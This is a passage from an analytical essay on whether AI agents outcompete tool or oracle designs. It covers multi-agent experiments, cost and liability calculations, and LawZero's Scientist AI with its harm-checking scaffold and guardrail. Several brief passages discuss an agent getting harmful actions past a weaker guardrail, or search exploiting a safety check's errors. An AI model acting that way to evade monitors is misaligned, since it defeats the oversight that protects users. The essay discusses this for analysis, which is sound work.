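Across all tasks and team designs, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, without waiting for each other. In *Minecraft*, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to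 another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so dividing the work only added messages between agents. All four team designs did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent in *Minecraft*.

A fixed token budget makes this worse. The tests allowed about 4,800 tokens per attempt on average, so each agent in a team of four would have only 1,200, including those it used for messages. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a coordinator took 27.7, and the hybrid took 44.3. Kim and colleagues also report that a single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a team with a coordinator. That is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets, because the two succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%). The number of turns is therefore the safer measure of the overhead.

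Checking by a coordinator reduced the rate at which agents left out facts they had already established to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Agents that worked separately, without this check, did worse than a single agent on four of the six tasks and only marginally better on a fifth.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once one agent can do about 45% of the tasks. If so, teams will add less as models improve, at least on today's tasks. But the figure is shaky. On office work, one agent scored 62.9% and a team of equals scored 66.4%. The relationship behind the estimate was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the similarity of results from the same test. Software repair and command-line work had only 20 tasks each, so the score for any one model and design typically has a margin of error of about 20 points.

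Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams of agents on questions that require several linked facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, a single agent consistently matched or beat a team. They explain this with the data processing inequality, since messages between agents can lose information. The explanation assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given. They expect teams to become competitive when it doesn't, or when the owner is willing to spend more in total. They also found that companies' controls for limiting a model's thinking can be unreliable, particularly for Google's Gemini 2.5, and that this can make teams look better than they are.

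### Paying for more agents

Owners don't have to keep budgets equal. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and assigns parts of it to other agents. On Anthropic's own test, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, the system divided the companies among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

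Teams also typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for one agent). Anthropic attributes most of the team's benefit to this extra token use. In a related web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether a team does better than one agent with the same number of tokens. It does show that several agents can make good use of many tokens when the material won't fit into one context window. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, which a single agent could not easily match however many tokens it used.

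Coordinating the agents took a good deal of engineering. Early versions started 50 agents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic had to teach the lead agent to specify a goal, an output format, suitable sources and clear boundaries for every assignment. The company considered most programming a poor fit for this approach because fewer parts of it can proceed independently.

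These findings concern models from 2025, and later ones may delegate better. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studied building web applications, still found a point beyond which the overhead of extra agents outweighs their benefit. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. Total token use can rise even while tokens per agent fall, because the number of agents may grow by a larger factor than tokens per agent shrink.

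The experiments also give some evidence about how capable Ngo's overseer would need to be. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary tests of web research, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with the reverse, in all three families of models. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored 42%, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. A coordinator may therefore need less ability than Ngo supposed, at least when the job is to divide up a search. Running a company or a research programme would be a much harder test of his claim.

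### Coordinating services and merging them

All these experiments measure the cost of coordination, which recurs with every task. Merging, which puts the abilities of several services into one network, has a one-time training cost. If coordination adds k dollars to each task and merging costs M dollars, merging pays off after M/k tasks. With coordination at 50 cents a task and training at $5 million, that is ten million tasks.

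None of the experiments measures M, and they can't show that Drexler's services would be hard to merge. Their teams consist of general models with different instructions, and each model could have attempted the whole task alone. A loss in *Minecraft* shows the effect of splitting up one capable agent, which is only indirect evidence about joining narrow systems that were always separate.

Developers have already paid most of M for abilities that a model can learn from text. Other abilities, such as controlling a particular robot or predicting the shape of a protein, may still need separate systems, and merging those into a language model could be expensive. But a general model can use a specialised program without absorbing it. The single agents that Kim and colleagues tested worked this way. In financial analysis, the agent searched the web and a database of company filings. In the office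 test, the agent had 16 tools and completed 62.9% of the tasks.

In Drexler's terms, each of those tools is a service and the model is the coordinator. Together they are an agent, because they choose and carry out actions towards a goal over many steps. Separate capabilities can therefore form an agent without being merged, provided one component is a general model that can decide which of the others to call. No such component existed in 2019, so Drexler's claim that integration would take substantial extra work was reasonable. The claim now applies mainly to work where the parts must share more information than their interfaces allow. For example, a route planner might return the best route without its reasons for rejecting the others. If a bridge on that route then closes, the agent has to call the planner again, whereas a merged system might already have the second-best route.

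## Whether the costs leave a lasting competitive gap

An agent that has to call a separate route planner again whenever a bridge closes costs slightly more to run than a system that combines the two. A difference of a few cents per trip could decide which system a taxi company buys, or it could be too small to matter next to the company's other expenses. To find out, the company has to compare the total costs of both designs over all its trips and consider how its rivals' costs will change over the same period.

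### The cost per task

The formula used earlier for a scaffold also gives the average cost of a task for either whole design:

cost per task = F/N + n × c,

with a one-off cost of F, N tasks, n steps per task and a cost of c per step. An agent built for the job has a one-off cost too, and it may be much larger than a scaffold's. Any shortfall in quality has to stay outside the formula, because a low average cost is no comfort to an owner whose system fails at the task.

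Suppose a company can either convert an oracle it already owns for $1 million and run it at 8 cents a step, or train an agent for $50 million and run it at 1 cent a step. Each task takes 100 steps.

| Number of tasks | Converted oracle, per task | Purpose-built agent, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $9.00 | $51.00 |
| 7 million | $8.14 | $8.14 |
| 100 million | $8.01 | $1.50 |
| 1 billion | $8.00 | $1.05 |

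Below seven million tasks, the converted oracle is cheaper. Above that, the one-off costs become a smaller share of the total, and the ratio between the two totals approaches eight, the ratio of the costs per step. Doing more tasks can therefore remove a gap caused by the one-off cost F, but not one caused by the cost per step c. A firm with a few thousand tasks would never recover the cost of training its own agent, but a developer that sells the same agent to all its customers can spread F over all their tasks.

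### Turning a cost multiple into time

An eightfold cost is easier to judge as a delay. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies three yearly trends: hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, developers spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms need a third as much to reach the same result. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down. If a converted system costs m times as much to run and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the lag in years is

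log m / log g.

For m = 8 and g = 10, that is 0.9 years, or about 11 months, so the owner of the converted system could do 11 months from now what the owner of the agent can do today.

But part of the tenfold growth comes from extra spending. An owner with a fixed budget benefits only from better hardware and algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that these improvements will cut the cost of running a fixed workload by a factor of at least four each year. It also cites measurements of how fast the market price of a given level of performance has fallen since 2023.

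| Yearly improvement | What improves | Lag for an eightfold cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Computing cost of a fixed workload | 18 months |
| 5 times | Market price, low estimate | 16 months |
| 10 times | Effective compute, including extra spending | 11 months |
| 13 times | Market price, high estimate | 10 months |

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones. An eightfold cost would mean a lag three to six times as long. This comparison only illustrates scale, because Raschka compared test scores rather than costs, and conversion did not cause the gap he measured.

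The formula also works only for costs that fall as computing improves. Suppose a reviewer paid $30 an hour spends 30 seconds on each step, which adds 25 cents. If the model's own work costs 1 cent, approval makes the step 26 times as expensive. If computing improves fourfold each year, the model's work will cost a sixty-fourth of a cent after three years. The reviewer will still add 25 cents, so approval will make the step about 1,600 times as expensive. It may also be impossible to express a shortfall in quality as a delay. If a car's scaffold has no way to describe ice, cheaper computing won't stop the car from skidding on it.

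### Fixed standards and head-to-head contests

If both designs improve at the same rate, the lag never closes. In the example, when there are many tasks, each costs about $8 with the converted oracle and $1 with the agent. If costs fall tenfold each year, after two years they are 8 cents and 1 cent. The converted oracle still costs eight times as much and is still 11 months behind, but the difference per task has shrunk from $7 to 7 cents.

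For work with a fixed standard, such as a translation accurate enough for a court, the dollar difference between two firms' costs matters more than the ratio. If checking and selling the translation costs another $5, the firms' total costs after two years are $5.08 and $5.01, an advantage of about 1.4% for the agent. *From AGI to ASI* calculates that a workload costing $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years if costs fall fourfold each year. A firm paying eight times as much for that workload would spend an extra $7 billion today, but less than $7,000 extra in ten years.

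Cheaper computing doesn't help the side with higher costs in a head-to-head contest, because its rival gets it too. An attacker and a defender might each spend $1 million searching for the same flaw in a program, with every search equally likely to be the one that finds it. If the defender's searches cost eight times as much, the defender runs one in nine of the total and finds the flaw first 11% of the time. Making searches ten times cheaper for both sides doesn't change that percentage. *From AGI to ASI* gives cyber-defence as an example of work in which falling costs lead both sides to use far more computing. It also treats adversarial work as an exception to its claim that older abilities will be good enough for many purposes.

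The two systems may not improve at the same rate. If agents speed up research on agents, their costs might fall twelvefold a year while the converted system's fall tenfold. The converted system's cost, as a multiple of the agent's, would then grow by a fifth each year, from 8 to almost 20 in five years. A better method can also shrink the multiple quickly, as later versions of Karan and Du's sampling did.

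### The case that agents win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents have an advantage in both usefulness and intelligence. Its economic argument starts from the premise that buyers want results, for which advice is only a substitute. A traveller wants to be at the airport rather than to have directions, and an investor wants profit rather than excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. Gwern points to YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning.

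The pressure to replace people grows as AI improves, because the person accounts for a growing share of the time and cost. Gwern expects owners to replace people even with a system that is worse in many respects, if it is much better in an important one, such as speed. A tool could therefore lose the market to an agent even if the tool gives better results.

This half of the argument is strong against tools that wait for a person, but it barely applies to an oracle inside an automatic scaffold, which also completes the task without waiting. Such a system is less competitive than an agent only if its steps cost more or its results are worse.

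The argument from intelligence applies to a scaffolded oracle. Gwern counts as actions both the choice of which data to collect and many choices a system makes while it thinks, such as which parts of its input to examine and how long to compute. A system that can make these choices should get more from the same resources.

Many of these choices, however, have no effect outside the computer. An oracle can decide how long to think about a question and still do nothing except answer it. Any system with some control over its own computation, including most modern language models, can therefore gain the advantage that comes from such choices. The advantage is specific to agents in the ordinary sense only when learning requires experiments in the world.

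One of Gwern's own examples suggests that a little freedom may be enough. If customers join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues instead of picking one queue at random, the longest waits fall dramatically, and choosing among three or more adds much less. Nobody has shown that AI systems follow the same pattern, but an oracle with a few well-chosen freedoms might get most of the benefit.

### The case for specialisation

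The computer scientist Boaz Barak doesn't think one design has to win. He accepts that people will build useful agents and does not insist on keeping a person in the loop. He argues that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. Developers would then add a light adapter to suit the predictor to each use. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind systems like GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, went into the predictor.

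At those proportions, a developer that has spent $1 billion on a predictor needs only about $1 million more to adapt it. An oracle and an agent could share nearly all their costs, and each could serve the customers it suits. An agent made this way is also a converted predictor, so the comparison is between a quick conversion and a thorough one.

Ord estimated that leading companies were close to spending as much on reinforcement learning as on all other training, which implies that turning a predictor into an agent is no longer a small part of the training cost. If the two shares are equal, an agent costs twice as much to train as the predictor inside it. A predictor's owner would already have paid half of the agent's cost but would have to pay the other half to catch up. The share of computation spent on reinforcement learning is also a poor measure of how much ability it adds, since a small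 amount of training can make a large difference to whether a model finishes a long task.

*From AGI to ASI* takes a position between these two. It holds that very capable AI does not strictly need to be an agent, but that the pressures on developers favour agents. Its account of falling costs suggests one reason. As AI makes more mental work cheap, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and the incentive to automate them rises. With a tool, one of those tasks is choosing among the options. If the AI's part of a job costs $8 and a person's choice costs $2, the choice makes up 20% of the total cost. If the AI's part then falls to 8 cents, the choice makes up 96%.

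The incentive in that example never exceeds $2 per task, however large the percentage becomes. An owner who thinks the person prevents more than $2 worth of mistakes per task has no reason to remove that person.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a real attempt to build a powerful system around a predictor. The design comes from LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. It is a hard case for both sides of the debate, because the designers want the system to support capable agents eventually but have ruled out a common way of making a predictor good at acting.

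The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. In the training data, measurements, proofs and program outputs are labelled as facts, and almost everything else is labelled as something that somebody said. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat is therefore recorded as a claim, and the Predictor has to work out what best explains why someone made it.

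The Scaffold decides what to ask the Predictor and what to do with the answers. Before it releases an answer, it asks how likely some specified harm would be if it released the answer, and how likely if it did not. It compares the two using log-odds,

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

where p₁ is the probability of harm with release and p₀ the probability without. If the result reaches a set threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance of harm from answering at 30%. If the chance were 1% without an answer, the difference would be 3.7. A rise from 1% to 1.1% would give only 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the Scaffold would withhold the first answer and release the second.

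With this check, each answer takes at least three estimates instead of one. Tripling the computation at every step corresponds to a lag of about six months at the tenfold rate. The Predictor also has a slower mode that averages over several sampled explanations. With ten explanations per estimate, each step would take at least 30 times the computation, which corresponds to a lag of nearly 18 months. Both figures probably exaggerate the gap, because conventional agents also reason at length before they act, and their owners often pay for separate monitoring.

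In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider the objection that a system that is not an agent will lose because competitive AI has to run experiments, gather information and adapt. They reply that the Predictor can stay passive while the whole system acts. The Scaffold can search the web, query databases and run programs, following rules that people can read and audit. If part of the system learns which searches to make, it has to judge them by whether they improve the Predictor's accuracy, not by whether they bring about some result in the world.

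The reply shows that the whole system could act, but competitors also differ in how well they act and at what price. The design's main restriction is a disadvantage here. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. Developers may not reward it for good results, or even choose between two versions of it by comparing their errors after release. This is meant to avoid training a system that learns to steer events, but researchers also used training on results to teach small models to keep up with a running game and to recover from their own mistakes.

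The Predictor can still learn from experience, but more slowly than a model in reinforcement learning, which can adjust after each batch of attempts. If the Scaffold takes an action and something goes wrong, engineers may record the event as an ordinary observation and include it in the data used to train a later version of the Predictor.

In other respects, the design should make conversion easier. It treats the Predictor's released answers as interventions, so a correctly trained Predictor would not make the prize-or-frog mistake of counting its own choice as evidence. Bengio also expects models that identify the causes of events to handle unfamiliar situations better. But the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the Scaffold has to supply all the necessary information at each step.

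Bengio described a way to build a full agent in an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin. The system would choose actions using the Predictor's estimates of the probability that each one achieves the user's goal and stays safe. Wiblin pointed out critics had once objected that this made the oracle too easy to turn into an agent.

In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Bengio addresses the tendency of search to pick out a predictor's mistakes. If engineers trained the acting part separately and it became much more capable than the safety check, it could find harmful proposals that the check wrongly passes. He proposes using the same model to act and to check, and having the Predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions on which it is unreliable. He says engineers could train this agent in a modified way with similar guarantees. The paper that followed in July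 does not cover the design of such an agent, so it is not yet possible to judge how much ability the modified training would recover.

The one-off cost is also much higher than the price of a scaffold. LawZero has to train a new model for Bengio and colleagues' Predictor, because an existing language model would already have learned to imitate people. Bengio told Wiblin that the method need not cost more than conventional training, but that a frontier model would cost billions of dollars. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will go towards more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure. If LawZero could afford a tenth of the leading companies' effective compute, it would be about a year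 behind them even if its design had no disadvantage.

A competitive gap of this kind reflects where investors put their money. Wiblin doubted that Bengio's design could be more capable, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies were too focused on competing with one another to try a different approach. The lack of investment fits both Wiblin's explanation and Bengio's, so it is weak evidence about the design's capability.

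LawZero appears to have published no performance results for a Scientist AI. The research listed on its website includes accounts of the design and an experiment on whether ordinary language models can detect disturbances to their internal values. Bengio and colleagues leave tests of several of their main assumptions to future work. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

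Bengio described two kinds of test to Wiblin. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with conventional models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would adapt existing open models. This second approach would lose the mathematical guarantees but quickly show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. For conversion, the most useful comparison would be on tasks that take many actions, because a predictor could match a conventional model at answering questions and still do worse on these tasks.

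LawZero may not need to compete with agents. Its first aim is a guardrail, which would estimate the harm from actions proposed by another company's agent and block the dangerous ones. This fits Barak's picture, in which the predictor and the agent do separate jobs. But a lag would still matter. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio said when he launched LawZero that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A guardrail a year behind could probably still stop an agent from carelessly deleting a database, but it would be much less reliable against an agent that was trying to get a harmful action past it.

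### When the gap changes sign

A fixed multiple suggests that one design is always ahead, but in chess the advantage moved from one design to the other. A chess engine that suggests moves to a person is a tool, and one that plays by itself is an agent. In "advanced chess", teams of people and engines play each other. Gwern describes how the human share of the work changed:

- At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders.
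- By the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were often not grandmasters let the engine do most of the playing. They still won games by choosing well among the moves it suggested.
- From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, which the opposing engine punished.
- People now mostly prepare the engine's opening moves before the game.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a player overrules the engine five times in a game. If the player's move is better three times and worse twice, and every difference matters equally, the team gains from having a person. After the engine improves, the player's move might be better once and worse four times, so the same person with the same habits is now a handicap. A player who overruled the engine only in the right cases would still help, but those cases become harder to recognise as the engine gets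 stronger.

Chess may exaggerate how quickly this happens, since the rules never change, the result is clear and an engine can practise against itself. But Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined the results of a broader set of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Working together brought a gain when people were better than the AI and a loss when the AI was better. Decision-making tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something had significantly better results.

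These experiments compare different tasks rather than following one task over time. But if AI overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the group where combining people and AI helps to the group where it hurts. The experiments predate current models, so more tasks have probably moved since. A tool can therefore start with a quality advantage over an agent and lose it even if the tool gets no worse.

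The comparison with the better of the two is also a demanding test. A hospital whose doctors can't legally leave a diagnosis to software may care only whether the tool makes its doctors better. And a person who doesn't improve the average result could still be worth having if they prevent a few very damaging errors, which an average score would barely reflect.

### Liability and law

If the owner has to pay for accidents, a safer system can be cheaper overall even though it costs more to run. A converted system has the advantage when

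extra cost per task < (p_agent − p_converted) × D,

where each p is the probability of a serious accident per task and D is what the owner has to pay for one.

In the earlier example, the converted oracle costs $7 more per task once the number of tasks is large. Suppose the agent causes one accident in 100,000 tasks and each accident costs its owner $1 million, or $10 per task on average. The converted oracle is then cheaper if it prevents more than 70% of the accidents. After two years of tenfold annual improvements, the extra cost is 7 cents per task, and the oracle only has to prevent more than 0.7% of the accidents. Liability therefore offsets a gap in computing costs more easily as time passes.

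It doesn't do the same for human approval. At 25 cents a step, a reviewer adds $25 to a task of 100 steps, but preventing every accident would save only $10. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, they would save $1.36. Reviewing a single plan, or only the riskiest step, would fit within the $10 more easily.

The calculation also depends on who pays for the damage. When an agent harms strangers and the law does not hold its owner responsible, D is close to zero for the person choosing the design. A company that one large claim would bankrupt stands to lose less than the full damage. Insurers could partly correct this by charging more for riskier systems, but Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses related to AI. That leaves the risk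 with the companies that use AI, but it helps a converted system only if insurers will treat that system differently from an agent.

They would need some way to tell which systems are safer. Andrew Forde, who leads AI research at the accounting firm KPMG Canada, told Patriquin that people trust a bridge because an engineer approved its design, inspectors keep checking it, and a serious mistake can end the engineer's career. AI has no similar safeguards so far. A system whose goals are written in a readable scaffold might be easier to certify than one whose goals are hidden in a network, and that advantage could be worth more to its owner than a difference in running costs.

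Legislators can also remove the gap directly. If a country requires a person to approve every large payment, all its banks bear the same cost, and none loses customers to a domestic rival that uses an unsupervised agent. The rule does not protect them from foreign banks, and regulation is weakest between armies, which have no common legislator. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The American armed forces long insisted that they would never use fully autonomous drones, but by 2019, according to Gwern, Pentagon papers were discussing weapons whose decisions people would only audit afterwards.
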